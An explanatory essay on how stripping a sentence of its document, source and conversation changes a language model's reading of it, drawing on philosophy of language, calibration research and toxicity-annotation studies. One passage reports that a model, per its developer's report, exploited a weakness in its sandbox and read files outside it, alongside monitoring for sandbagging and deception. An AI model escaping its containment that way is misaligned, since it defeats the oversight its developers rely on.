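# Isolated sentences and full documents: how context changes an AI model's reading of a passage

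## Asking a model about one sentence, with or without its surroundings

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. Many people now paste other people's writing into chatbots built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and ask what it means, whether it is true, or whether it is biased. When people are already arguing about a passage, some users open a new session and paste only the sentence at issue, without mentioning the document, the author or the dispute. They hope that leaving out this context will prevent the model from taking a side.

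The *target sentence* is the sentence the user asks about. *Context-stripping* means giving the model that sentence without the document, author or conversation it came from, and the model's answer is then an *isolated reading*. A *full-context reading* is the model's answer when it also sees the whole document.

The best available counts are of a related habit, in which users of the social network X tag the chatbot Grok beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault and colleagues, cited in *Fact-check?* (2026), counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (2026) sorted such prompts by purpose and found that 17.8% asked for verification of a claim, while 4.4% asked Grok to explain, summarise or translate a particular piece of content. Most users (76.8%) sent a single prompt, so they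 had no answer to a different wording for comparison.

### Five words in a new chat

An early example of context-stripping comes from LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Worley (2023), in *Extrapolating from Five Words*, starts from the idea that a writer can get only about five words across to a large audience, and proposes using a language model to find out what people will take those words to mean. Worley came to the idea by accident, after asking Claude to summarise an article at a link. Claude could not open links, so it made up a summary from the title in the web address. Some details were wrong, but the gist was close.

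Worley then tried the trick on purpose, with the phrase "the problem of the criterion matters". The problem of the criterion is an old philosophical puzzle about how one can recognise knowledge without a standard, or choose a standard without already having some knowledge. Asked what a LessWrong post with that title would contain, Claude produced claims that Worley would never make. Worley suspected that naming the forum had skewed the answer towards its reputation, and left the name out of the next prompt. Asked simply what the words mean, Claude gave roughly what Worley expected a reader to take away. When Worley replaced "matters" with "important", Claude described a difference in nuance.

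A commenter objected to that last step because Claude had seen both wordings and could contrast them, whereas real readers see only one and don't know the alternatives. Worley replied that each query had gone into a new chat, to avoid "contamination from earlier context", but then conceded that this one had not. The exception matters because the claim that the method detects small changes in wording depended on that query.

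Another commenter pointed out that a model will give the reading of a generic writer, while most messages have a particular audience. In reply, one person suggested asking the model to answer as a scientist, a conspiracy theorist or an ordinary member of the public, and reported that its answers for the phrase "wear a mask" differed in sensible ways. Somebody then asked for a study showing that such answers match those of real people in each group, but nobody in the thread answered.

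Isolation suits Worley's purpose because the audience will see the phrase on its own. A sentence from a report is different because it had other sentences around it when its author wrote it and when its first readers saw it.

### What the model receives

A model's answer depends on its training and on the text it is given. The user cannot change the training but can change part of the text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this text, called the context window, to a working memory. The context window includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product), every message so far, any documents or images, and descriptions of the tools the model may use.

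*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) writes the input as

$$I = S + M + q$$

where *S* is the system prompt, *M* is stored memory about the user, *q* is the user's query, and the plus sign means joining one text to the next. With the earlier turns of the conversation, *H*, and a pasted document, *D*, written out separately, this becomes

$$I = S + M + H + D + q.$$

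The model draws its answer from a probability distribution that depends on all of *I*. Any part of *I* can therefore affect the answer, and the same input can produce different answers on different runs. When someone pastes one sentence into a new chat, *H* is empty and *D* contains only that sentence, but *S* and *M* may still be present.

The system prompt also matters when a model is asked about one sentence. Anthropic's web and mobile apps put one at the start of every conversation, according to the company's *System prompts*. The version dated 9 November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), tells the model to treat politicians of every side the same way and lets it decline a yes-or-no answer on a contested issue. Both rules bear on a question like "is this sentence biased?" Another rule tells the model to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for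 clarification, so it will tend to interpret a bare sentence where a human reader might have asked "where is this from?" The model then has to fall back on a *default reading*. In an example from Language Log's *Conversational common ground*, Claude took a question about Anthropic's model Fable 5 to be about the video game Fable.

Claude's published system prompt may be incomplete. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that Claude could describe rules for ending a conversation that appear nowhere in the published text. Claude attributed them to extra blocks that the app adds for particular features, but that is the model's own account of its input. Willison uses another company's model to summarise changes to Claude's prompts, mainly because Claude's own prompt might bias its view of them.

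Stored memory is harder to see. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts but leaves out politics, religion and health unless the user opts in. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the sources listed under an answer may not include every factor. Users also don't choose everything that is stored, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) distinguishes memories that a user requests from those that the model infers and saves unprompted.

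Information from earlier chats has spoiled at least one informal experiment. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes giving ChatGPT an ambiguous photograph of the local neighbourhood and asking it to guess the location. ChatGPT had access to the town's name from previous conversations, so Willison had to start again.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how stored memories affect 18 models' answers. The researchers paired sets of memories with new questions and had another model grade the answers for inappropriate influence from the memories. The median failure rate was 53% when the memories concerned an unrelated part of the user's life, and 97% when they recorded the user's beliefs or attributes and the question called for an answer independent of them. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers searched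 for pairs that provoke failures and kept the ones that did. They still show that memories from earlier sessions can strongly influence answers in a new one.

Users can exclude most of this. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a "Personalized" and an "Unpersonalized" form of temporary chat, and only the second excludes memory, custom instructions and plugins. Claude's incognito chats ignore existing memory but can still use the user's custom styles and personal preferences, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Programmers who use Claude through its API avoid the consumer apps' system prompt.

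In *Personal thoughts on Opus 4.5's soul document*, Weiss (2026) asked Claude for its opinion of a long document about Claude's own character. Weiss presented the sections separately, with minimal context, so that Claude's view of one would not affect its view of the next, but admits to "quite a lot of contamination" from the app's system message and from a custom writing style modelled on a video game.

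### One sentence in two reports

An invented example will help from here on. Two safety reports on an AI system contain the same sentence:

> We found no evidence that the model deceived users.

In Report A, the sentence before it is "We ran 4,000 tests." In Report B, it is "Time allowed only two tests."

The sentence is true in both reports and has the same narrow meaning, that the authors looked for deception and did not find it, but readers can conclude more from it in Report A. Suppose the system deceives users in one test out of a hundred, the tests are independent, and the testers always notice. Two tests would then both come up clean about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), so Report B's result is almost what one would expect from a deceptive system. The chance of 4,000 clean tests in a row is 0.99 to the power of 4,000, which is effectively zero. Report A therefore comes close to ruling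 out deception at that rate, while Report B provides almost no evidence against it.

Sentences of this form are common in real reports. In a document on its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-horizon deception. The preceding sentence reports a less serious kind of misbehaviour in under 0.01% of monitored completions. The next paragraph reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity. Someone who read only the quoted sentence would not know about the lesser misbehaviour or the sandbox incident.

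### Four things that "context" covers

Advice to give a model "more context" or "less context" runs together several kinds of information, and the two reports help to separate them.

The *surrounding text* is the rest of the document, including the line that gives the number of tests as 4,000 or two. Researchers can vary only this text and keep the target sentence fixed. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) does this in having models detect the human values expressed in political texts. The models get the target sentence by itself, with up to two sentences on either side, or with the full document.

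A *source cue* is information about who wrote or published a text. The company that built the system, a competitor, or a university might have written Report B, but the number of tests would be the same in each case.

The conversation and the person asking also provide context, such as earlier turns, stored memories, or a remark like "I think this company is lying". This context can affect the model's reading through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with the user.

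The wording of the question can also affect how a model reads a sentence. "What does this sentence claim?" and "How is this sentence misleading?" invite different answers about the same text. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its programming tool Claude Code, warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even if the work is sound.

Pasting a sentence on its own removes both the surrounding text and the cue about its source, so if the answer changes, the user cannot tell which removal was responsible. The wording of the question also remains a possible influence, because the user has to ask something.

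### Three senses of "neutral"

People who strip context usually want a "neutral" reading, and the word has at least three senses here.

*Cue independence* means that the answer does not depend on information that should not count. To test for it, one changes only the company's name on Report B and checks whether the answer changes. Someone first has to decide which information should not count, and that can be contentious. A company's name should not affect what the sentence claims, but a reader deciding whether to believe the claim may reasonably care that the company was assessing its own product.

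*Fidelity* means that the answer matches what the sentence conveys in its document. Testing for it requires a standard outside the model, usually human judgement, and human judges differ. *Fact-check?* describes a study in which Grok-3's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Those verdicts were about truth rather than meaning, but people judging fidelity are likely to disagree too.

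*Stability* means that the answer stays the same across equivalent wordings and repeated runs. Models' answers can be unstable even on yes-or-no questions. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compared models' verdicts on a question with their verdicts on its negation, and found cases where the two disagreed. In those cases, a measure taken from the models' internal activity still predicted the original verdict, with a score of 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that some instability arises when a model turns a judgement into an answer, and that the judgement itself may be more stable.

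A reading can pass in one sense and fail in another. Suppose a model sees only the target sentence and answers, on every run and however the question is worded, that the report clears the system of deception. This answer is stable and can't depend on the company's name, which the model never saw, but it is badly wrong for Report B. Now suppose the model sees all of Report B with the company's name attached, and correctly answers that two tests show very little. That reading is faithful, but it fails cue independence if the model would have read the same report more favorably had it come from another company. A model might also ignore the name and answer correctly, then reverse its answer when the user rephrases the question.

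Stripping away the surrounding text makes the trade-off between cue independence and fidelity especially sharp. Without their neighbours, the sentences from Report A and Report B are the same input, so the model's answers can differ only by chance. No unconditional verdict on the strength of the evidence can be right for both. A conditional answer, such as "this depends on how much testing they did", could be right for both, but it leaves the user to resolve the question.

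### Why both sides have a point

The argument for isolation is that a model cannot react directly to what it never receives. A user who suspects that a company's name, a party label or the user's own known opinions will bias the answer can leave them out instead of trusting the model to disregard them. Software developers already rely on this idea. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends having a fresh session review finished work, on the grounds that the session that wrote the code is biased towards it and a reviewer without that history judges the result "on its own terms". OpenAI's *How to ask ChatGPT about its features* suggests starting a new chat when earlier context seems to cause confusion. Anthropic also acknowledges that accuracy and recall fall as the context window fills, which is another reason to leave material out.

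Those who want the full document can reply that the number of tests helps a reader judge how much the sentence is worth, so a user who deletes it to keep out bias also deletes evidence. The comparison with code review can support their side too. Anthropic's fresh reviewer sees the entire change and the criteria for judging it, and lacks only the reasoning that produced the change. An equivalent test for Report B would give a fresh session the whole report, including the two tests, and withhold the company's name and the argument about it.

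## What a model supplies when the context is missing

Someone who pastes a single sentence into a new chat usually just wants to know what it means. Philosophers of language have argued for about fifty years over whether a sentence has a meaning independent of its context.

Katz (1977), in *Propositional Structure and Illocutionary Force*, describes a thought experiment very close to context-stripping. An ideal speaker of a language receives "an anonymous letter containing just one sentence", with no clue to the sender's motive or to the circumstances. For Katz, a theory of sentence meaning should describe whatever the reader would still know about the sentence, and everything else belongs to how somebody used it.

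According to Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, Katz thought that this division loses nothing in principle, because a longer sentence could express by itself whatever a speaker means by a sentence in some context. For example, a person who mutters "Thank God, he's gone" could have said that the man who had just asked a stupid question had left the room. People use the short version because the context makes the extra words unnecessary.

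In *Literal meaning* (1978), Searle rejected the idea that every sentence has a meaning in a "null context", and he extended the argument in a sequel, *The Background of Meaning* (1980). In his view, a sentence's meaning generally determines its truth conditions only against a background of assumptions and practices that are not part of that meaning.

One of Searle's examples is the verb "cut". If someone tells you to cut the grass and you stab it with a knife, you have not done what they asked, nor have you if they tell you to cut the cake and you run it over with a lawnmower. Yet "cut" is literal in both orders, and Searle denies that it is ambiguous. The orders call for different actions because of what everyone knows about lawns and cakes. If that background changes, so does what counts as following the order. At a firm that slices turf into strips for customers who want a lawn quickly,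 an employee told to cut the grass would fail to do so by mowing it.

A sentence can't state all the assumptions behind it, although Katz's principle would suggest that it could. Drawing on Searle's examples, Recanati explains that there is no end to these assumptions, and that each added phrase depends on more of them. For example, "Cut the grass to an even height with a mower" still doesn't specify that the mower should be running.

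If Searle is right, pasting in the whole document doesn't give a model a complete context either. Report A gives the number of tests as 4,000 but doesn't mention that anybody read the results, so readers assume that somebody did. Both isolated and full-context readings rest on unstated assumptions, but isolated readings rest on many more.

### What the bare sentence still means

*Semantic minimalism*, a view opposed to Searle's, holds that every well-formed declarative sentence has a complete content, which depends on context only where the words or grammar call for it. A minimalist can say that "Bill cut the grass" is true if Bill cut the grass by any method, and that his using a mower is part of what the speaker communicated rather than part of the sentence's content.

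*Semantic content and utterance context* (Borg and Fisher, 2021) places minimalism at one end of a spectrum of five positions. One of its test cases is a line from J. K. Rowling's 2008 Harvard speech, "I had an old typewriter". Suppose the typewriter dated from 1983. In the speech, the sentence seems true. Now suppose the police have caught a thief with a valuable nineteenth-century typewriter, and they ask Rowling whether she ever owned an old one. The same sentence about the same machine now seems false. The five positions explain this change differently.

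| Position | Account of "I had an old typewriter" |
|---|---|
| Minimalism | The sentence has one content on both occasions, perhaps "old by some standard". What changes is what the speaker communicates with it. |
| Indexicalism | The sentence has a hidden slot for a comparison class, and context fills it, much as context fills in who "I" is. |
| Contextualism | Hearers add "by 1990s technological standards", although nothing in the words or grammar requires it. |
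| Semantic relativism | The content stays the same, but its truth depends on a standard outside the sentence. |
| Occasion-sensitivity | Meaning always depends deeply on the occasion of use. |

Even minimalists accept that readers need context to know who "I" refers to, to choose between the senses of an ambiguous word, and to complete a fragment. Borg and Fisher know of nobody who thinks that words and grammar alone determine what a sentence means. So on all these views, "We found no evidence that the model deceived users" is incomplete on its own, because the reader doesn't know who "we" are or which model they tested.

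If the reader has those two facts, the sentence's minimal content is that these authors found no such evidence about this model, which would be true even if they had never looked. Readers naturally take the sentence to mean that the authors did look, but they are adding that themselves. Borg and Fisher give a more striking example, Rowling's "I still had a daughter whom I adored", whose minimal content would be true of someone who had kidnapped another person's child.

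Critics ask what use minimal content is if speakers don't intend it and hearers don't notice it. Minimalists reply that people fall back on it when communication breaks down, and that speakers are strictly liable for it. This matters for disputed passages. A reader checking whether Report B contains a false statement needs the minimal content, and the rest of the report may add little, but a reader deciding whether to trust the system needs to know about the two tests.

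### An average over possible documents

Katz's ideal speaker knows the language but nothing about where the letter came from. A language model, by contrast, learns its language from documents, so it also learns which kinds of sentence appear in which kinds of document, and it may recognise a famous quotation. These associations still affect its answer when the prompt leaves out the source.

Probability theory gives a compact way to describe the result. Let *s* be the target sentence, *q* the question and *a* an answer, and let *c* range over the possible contexts, chosen so that exactly one of them is the real one. Then

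$$p(a \mid s, q) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s, q)\; p(a \mid s, q, c).$$

The left side is the probability of the answer when the sentence is read in isolation. The right side is the average of the answer's probability across all possible contexts, weighted by how likely each context is given only the sentence and the question.

Take the sentence from the two safety reports, and suppose that only two contexts are possible. A model that sees the bare sentence gives a weight of 0.8 to a report with thousands of tests, like Report A, and 0.2 to a report with hardly any, like Report B. With Report A in view, it would give a reassuring reading ("this is good evidence that the system doesn't deceive users") with probability 0.95. With Report B in view, the probability would be 0.15. The isolated reading is then reassuring with probability

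$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.76 + 0.03 = 0.79.$$

0.79 is slightly too low for Report A and more than five times too high for Report B. A model that always gave its most likely answer would reassure the user on every run, without showing that one context in five supports the opposite answer.

If four out of five such sentences really do come from well-tested reports, 0.79 is a sensible estimate for a sentence picked at random. But people who strip context rarely pick sentences at random. They paste in the ones that somebody is arguing about, and people may well argue more about sentences that rest on thin evidence. If half of the disputed sentences come from reports like Report B, the right weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the sum falls to 0.55. Leaving out the dispute keeps the model from taking a side, but it also hides from the model a sign that this sentence may be unusual.

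The question appears in both factors on the right side, so its wording can affect the answer in two ways. Asking "How is this sentence misleading?" might make thin reports seem more likely, and it might also change what the model writes about any given report. Suppose the wording changes only the weights, to 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of a reassuring reading then drops to 0.39, even though the sentence is the same.

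The equation is an identity, so it holds for any consistent set of probabilities. It doesn't describe the steps inside the network, which doesn't have to list contexts or multiply anything. Real models may also violate the equation. Suppose a model assigns the weights and conditional probabilities above but gives the reassuring reading on 90% of runs when it sees only the sentence. Then the contexts it treats as likely can't fully account for its answer. One possible reason is that the model leans towards certain answers whatever the sentence is.

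### Leaning towards an answer

Researchers can also measure such a lean by removing the sentence itself. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Calibrate Before Use*. They showed it two short film reviews, one labelled "Negative" and one labelled "Positive", and then asked it to label a third, but wrote "N/A" in place of the third review. An unbiased model would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

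"Calibrate Before Use" traced this kind of bias in GPT-3 to a preference for labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in the training data. A label's position could outweigh its frequency. When three of the four examples in the prompt were positive but the last was negative, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

Their correction, *contextual calibration*, uses the result for "N/A" as a baseline. If $\hat{p}$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels for a real input, and $\hat{p}_{cf}$ is the list for a content-free input, the corrected scores are

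$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat{p}_{cf})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0.$$

The correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label got for "N/A", and the answer is the label with the largest result. The softmax function turns these scores back into probabilities without changing their order. For example, if a real review gets 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative", the uncorrected answer is "Positive". After the correction, "Positive" scores 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and "Negative" scores 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer becomes "Negative". With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

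The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but the gain depended on the choice of content-free input. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction. It rose to 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. If these inputs were equally empty, they should have given the same baseline. Searle's doubt about the null context applies here too, since even "N/A" appears in some kinds of document more than others.

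Later studies found that the lean persists in newer models and that "N/A" is an unreliable way to remove it. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five fairly small models on sorting sentences into two classes, and varied the two words used as class labels. With "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" for nearly all 200 sentences. With "yes" and "no", two of the five answered "yes" for nearly every sentence. Two models nearly always chose "unsafe" over "safe", whatever the order of the examples. Only "strong" and "weak" worked properly for all five models.

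A model that ignores the sentence in this way still gets half the answers right when the two classes are the same size, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that guesses at random. Guo and Yuan therefore measured how far the odds between the two words moved from one sentence to the next. They also tried several corrections on 45 cases in which a model had collapsed onto one word. Calibration with content-free inputs repaired 16 of them. Subtracting the model's average bias over a batch of real sentences restored the balance between the two words in all 45 and accuracy in 36. Accuracy could not be recovered in the other nine because the models' scores carried no information about the sentences. The batch method relies on the right answers being evenly split, as they were in this experiment. If every sentence in the batch were misleading, the correction would wrongly label some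 of them as not misleading.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured the lean in 12 models, some of them much larger, and found that bigger models and those trained to follow instructions usually lean less. The models leaned moderately towards "no" on yes-or-no questions, so the direction of the lean varies. The researchers compared different corrections only on two small open models from Meta. For the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, the "N/A" correction raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on yes-or-no questions but lowered it by 9 to 14 points on questions with four options. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the content-free correction to labels of several words, because models may also favour a label for its length.

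Bhatt and Ivanova also applied the correction that worked in one set-up to another. When they changed the wording of the prompt, the correction kept most of its benefit in only 10% of cases, and the result was the same when they changed the model. So nobody can measure a chatbot's lean towards "yes, this is biased" once and subtract it from every later answer.

An ordinary user can't see these probabilities but can still use a rough version of the batch method. Before trusting the answer to "is this sentence misleading?", the user can ask the same question, in the same words, about a dozen similar sentences, some plainly misleading and some plainly fine. If the model answers "yes" to nearly all of them, its "yes" about the disputed sentence is very weak evidence that the sentence is misleading.

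### Whose context the default fits

Calibration addresses a model's preference for certain answers, but it does not show which context an answer assumes when the prompt allows several. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examines this assumed context using incomplete questions that people put to chatbots. Passages stripped of their context leave a similar gap for the model to fill.

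The researchers began with 3,580 questions from five collections used to compare models. Three models agreed that 1,881 of these needed more context. For each of those, the researchers had models generate follow-up questions with possible answers. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" might be paired with the follow-up question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". Human annotators checked a sample of the follow-up questions and judged about 76% of them important.

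The team then ran contests between pairs of models, with people and other models as judges. In the standard version, neither the contestants nor the judges saw any context. In a second version, only the judges saw it, so they were judging answers written without it. In a third, the contestants saw it too.

Adding context raised agreement among the model judges by about 3 to 10 percentage points. Agreement among the human judges rose by about 3 to 5 points in most comparisons, but the gain was statistically significant for only one pair of contestants. Judges also cited style, tone or length less often. The higher agreement suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from judges imagining different users. It does not prove that the verdicts were better, since judges with the same checklist tend to agree even if the checklist is bad.

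Context also changed who won. Without it, human judges preferred Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When contestants and judges both had it, they preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Both the answers and the judges' information had changed, so this result alone doesn't show which caused the reversal. In another version, the contestants answered the bare question and only the judges saw the context, a description of the user. The model judges then reversed their preference in all three contests, although one had been almost a tie without context. The human judges' preferences reversed only when the contestants also had the context and could adapt their answers to it.

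Malaviya and colleagues also asked which users the default answers suit. They collected GPT-4o's answers to questions without context and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. The answers suited people with a basic grasp of the subject better than experts. They also seemed to fit Western cultural settings, middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Because the ratings came from a model, the team checked them against human ratings for 75 questions. The correlation was 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the income finding is weak. GPT-4o is also an older model, and current models may have different defaults.

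Still, the result suggests that a model with no information about the reader may write for a particular kind of reader anyway. A *default reading*, the interpretation a model gives when nothing in the prompt settles an ambiguity, can reflect a point of view that the user never suggested. If a model reads an isolated sentence from an Indian court ruling as an American newspaper reader would, removing the name of the court has not made the reading more neutral.

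### Guessing without saying so

A guess about context would do less harm if the model's answer made it explicit. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested how often models respond to ambiguous questions with a request for clarification. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" is ambiguous because the air date depends on the country.

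The researchers put the questions to ten models in two ways. When they asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised ambiguous ones fairly often, in many cases 60% to 80% of the time. When they just asked the question, typically more than 95% of responses contained an answer, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

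Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their recognition of ambiguity is less impressive than it looks. Some of their success may come from a bias towards the word "ambiguous", like the bias towards "circle". Even a model that labels too many questions ambiguous could mention possible ambiguity in its answers, but these models hardly ever did. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful, which does little to encourage expressions of doubt. Product instructions can also discourage them, as Claude's system prompt does.

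All ten models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current models, so the percentages may no longer hold. The gap between the two ways of asking suggests an easy precaution with any model. A user who has only the sentence can first ask what information would change its interpretation, then ask for the interpretation.

In one part of the experiment, the models also received relevant passages from Wikipedia. Their answers became more accurate, but they asked for clarification even less often and did not get better at recognising ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that the models take the mere presence of supporting text as a sign that the question has an answer. If so, a long document that omits the number of tests could make a model more confident about the target sentence without giving it any better grounds for that confidence.

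The other result is that, compared with people, the models too often attributed ambiguity to two things sharing a name and too rarely to unclear scope, as when "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent or a single battle. The gap in "We found no evidence" is closer to one of scope, since the reader doesn't know how widely the authors looked. A model might therefore identify the ambiguity as which company "we" refers to and miss the more important gap.

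### Words that no document settles

More context would resolve the ambiguity in the two safety reports, but some questions stay open even when the model has the whole document. Suppose a user pastes in all of Report B and asks whether the sentence is "misleading". The word could mean that the sentence is false, that it will leave most readers with a false belief, or that the authors meant to deceive. The sentence is fine by the first standard but probably not by the second. The third depends on the authors' intent, which may not be clear from the report.

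*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines *ambiguity collapse* as what happens when a model encounters a term with several legitimate interpretations and produces only one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over and justify a meaning. The definition excludes terms that clearly have one correct sense. A model that silently picks one standard for "misleading" has therefore collapsed an ambiguity, while a model that reads Report B's sentence as if it came from Report A has made an ordinary error, because the document settles the meaning.

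Their article makes a conceptual argument and illustrates it with cases from elsewhere. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue so that it could comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". The Bible contains passages that come close to that description. A "yes" or "no" hides that the Bible is a borderline case, and the article suggests that a short explanation of why it could go either way would have served the district better. The same worry applies, with higher stakes, when judges ask models for the ordinary meaning of a legal term.

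They call it *normative smuggling* when a model's own criteria replace the user's and the result looks like a plain description. This risk applies directly to people who want a neutral reading. They cite research showing that different models work with different implicit definitions of "hate speech". A user who asks a model whether a sentence is hate speech therefore gets a verdict under a definition that the user never chose and probably never sees. Hiding the author's name doesn't prevent this, because the model is choosing a definition for a term in the user's own question.

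Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people pick one interpretation of something ambiguous all the time, and that a model often has to do the same to be of any use. But they see three differences. Very many people put their questions to the same few systems, so one system's usual interpretation spreads widely. Users tend to treat a polished answer as final, where they might argue with a friend's opinion. And a court or medical body that fixes a definition has named members, published reasons and some route of appeal, which a chatbot lacks. The second claim is the most open to doubt, and they state it cautiously.

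Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss research in which a panel of models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The models disagreed about how to apply the principle on humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. The researchers who ran the test saw this as a defect and proposed tighter rules or a fixed method of interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people also disagree about such a principle, and that if all the models had agreed, there would still have been a choice between readings, but nobody would have noticed it. Similarly, if a user pastes one sentence into three different chatbots and gets the same verdict from each, the sentence may be that clear, or the models may share a default reading.

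## What is lost when the surrounding text is removed

When a model has to guess the context of an isolated sentence, the missing fact is often only a line or two away in the original document. Pronouns are the simplest case. If the next sentence of Report B were "It crashed once", a reader would need the earlier text to know whether "it" meant the AI system or the testing software. Descriptions can also be ambiguous. A report on two systems may explain on its first page that "the model" always means the smaller one. Someone who sees only "We found no evidence that the model deceived users" will probably assume that "the model" is the company's best-known product.

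Neighbouring text can also narrow a claim. A sentence under the heading "Results in English" applies only to English, although it seems to apply to all languages when read alone.

Writers often concede a point before they answer it. "Granted, the system passed every test" sounds like praise until the next sentence, "But its developers wrote the tests." A user who pastes in only the first sentence gives the model the concession without the author's answer to it.

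Irony and quotation depend heavily on the preceding words. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) give the example of "Great argument!", which looks like praise until the reader sees that it answers a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid". In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out that a moderator would probably take "Keep the hell out" as abuse without seeing the previous post, which asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

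Readers can also learn from what a writer leaves out, but only if they know what to expect there. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) uses a story in which Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable. Without Leslie's question, a reader would take Jane's reply as praise for the coffee and could not tell that she left a question unanswered.

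### Toxic comments with and without the previous post

The best counts of how often context changes a reading come from research on toxic comments, those rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Pavlopoulos and colleagues took 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors talk to one another. One group of crowd workers saw each comment alone, and another saw it with the previous comment and the discussion's title. No worker was in both groups, so no one who saw a comment alone could remember its context from earlier.

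The group that saw the comments in context and the group that saw them alone disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were judged toxic only in context, and four only in isolation. Only three people in each group judged each comment, so ordinary disagreement could explain some of the 13. In a larger experiment, workers judged 10,000 comments alone and 10,000 different ones with context. They found 0.6% toxic without context and 1.5% with it.

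Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found the opposite on Twitter. Their workers judged 8,018 tweets with the earlier part of the thread in view. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the same tweets without the thread. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive in isolation but 10% in context.

Swearing explains much of the difference. The correlation between a tweet containing profanity and workers calling it abusive was 0.77 when they saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw it in context. In one case, a user seems to be swearing at somebody and hanging up the phone, but is joking about a call that another user has just described.

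Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, went back to the 1,070 tweets on which the two verdicts differed. In 81% of these, the verdict had gone from toxic to non-toxic once the workers saw the context. One of the researchers then sorted the tweets by the reason for the change:

| Reason for the change | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers really did need the context | 55% |
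| The verdict in isolation was a mistake, whatever the context | 21% |
| The tweet was unclear either way | 14% |
| The verdict in context was a mistake, perhaps because the context misled the workers | 10% |

This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that nearly half of the changes were not corrections that only the context could have supplied.

Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news sites, that raters had already judged alone, and had new raters judge them with the previous post shown. With this context, the share of raters who found a post toxic fell for 24.3% of the posts and rose for 9.6%. Most of these shifts were too small to change the majority's verdict, which stayed the same for 94.7% of the posts. Because the two sets of ratings came from different people, some of the shift may not be due to context. Xenos and colleagues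 call their result consistent with the earlier Wikipedia study, but in that study more verdicts moved towards toxic than away from it.

Menini and colleagues attribute the difference in direction to the platform, the small Wikipedia sample and the amount of context, since their own workers saw all the earlier tweets that could be retrieved instead of one previous comment. The starting points also matter. In isolation, workers found only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments toxic but called 1,472 of the tweets abusive, so few of the Wikipedia verdicts could fall. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also asked the group with context whether the previous comment was more or less toxic than the target, to make sure that people read it. That question may have made raters more alert to hostility.

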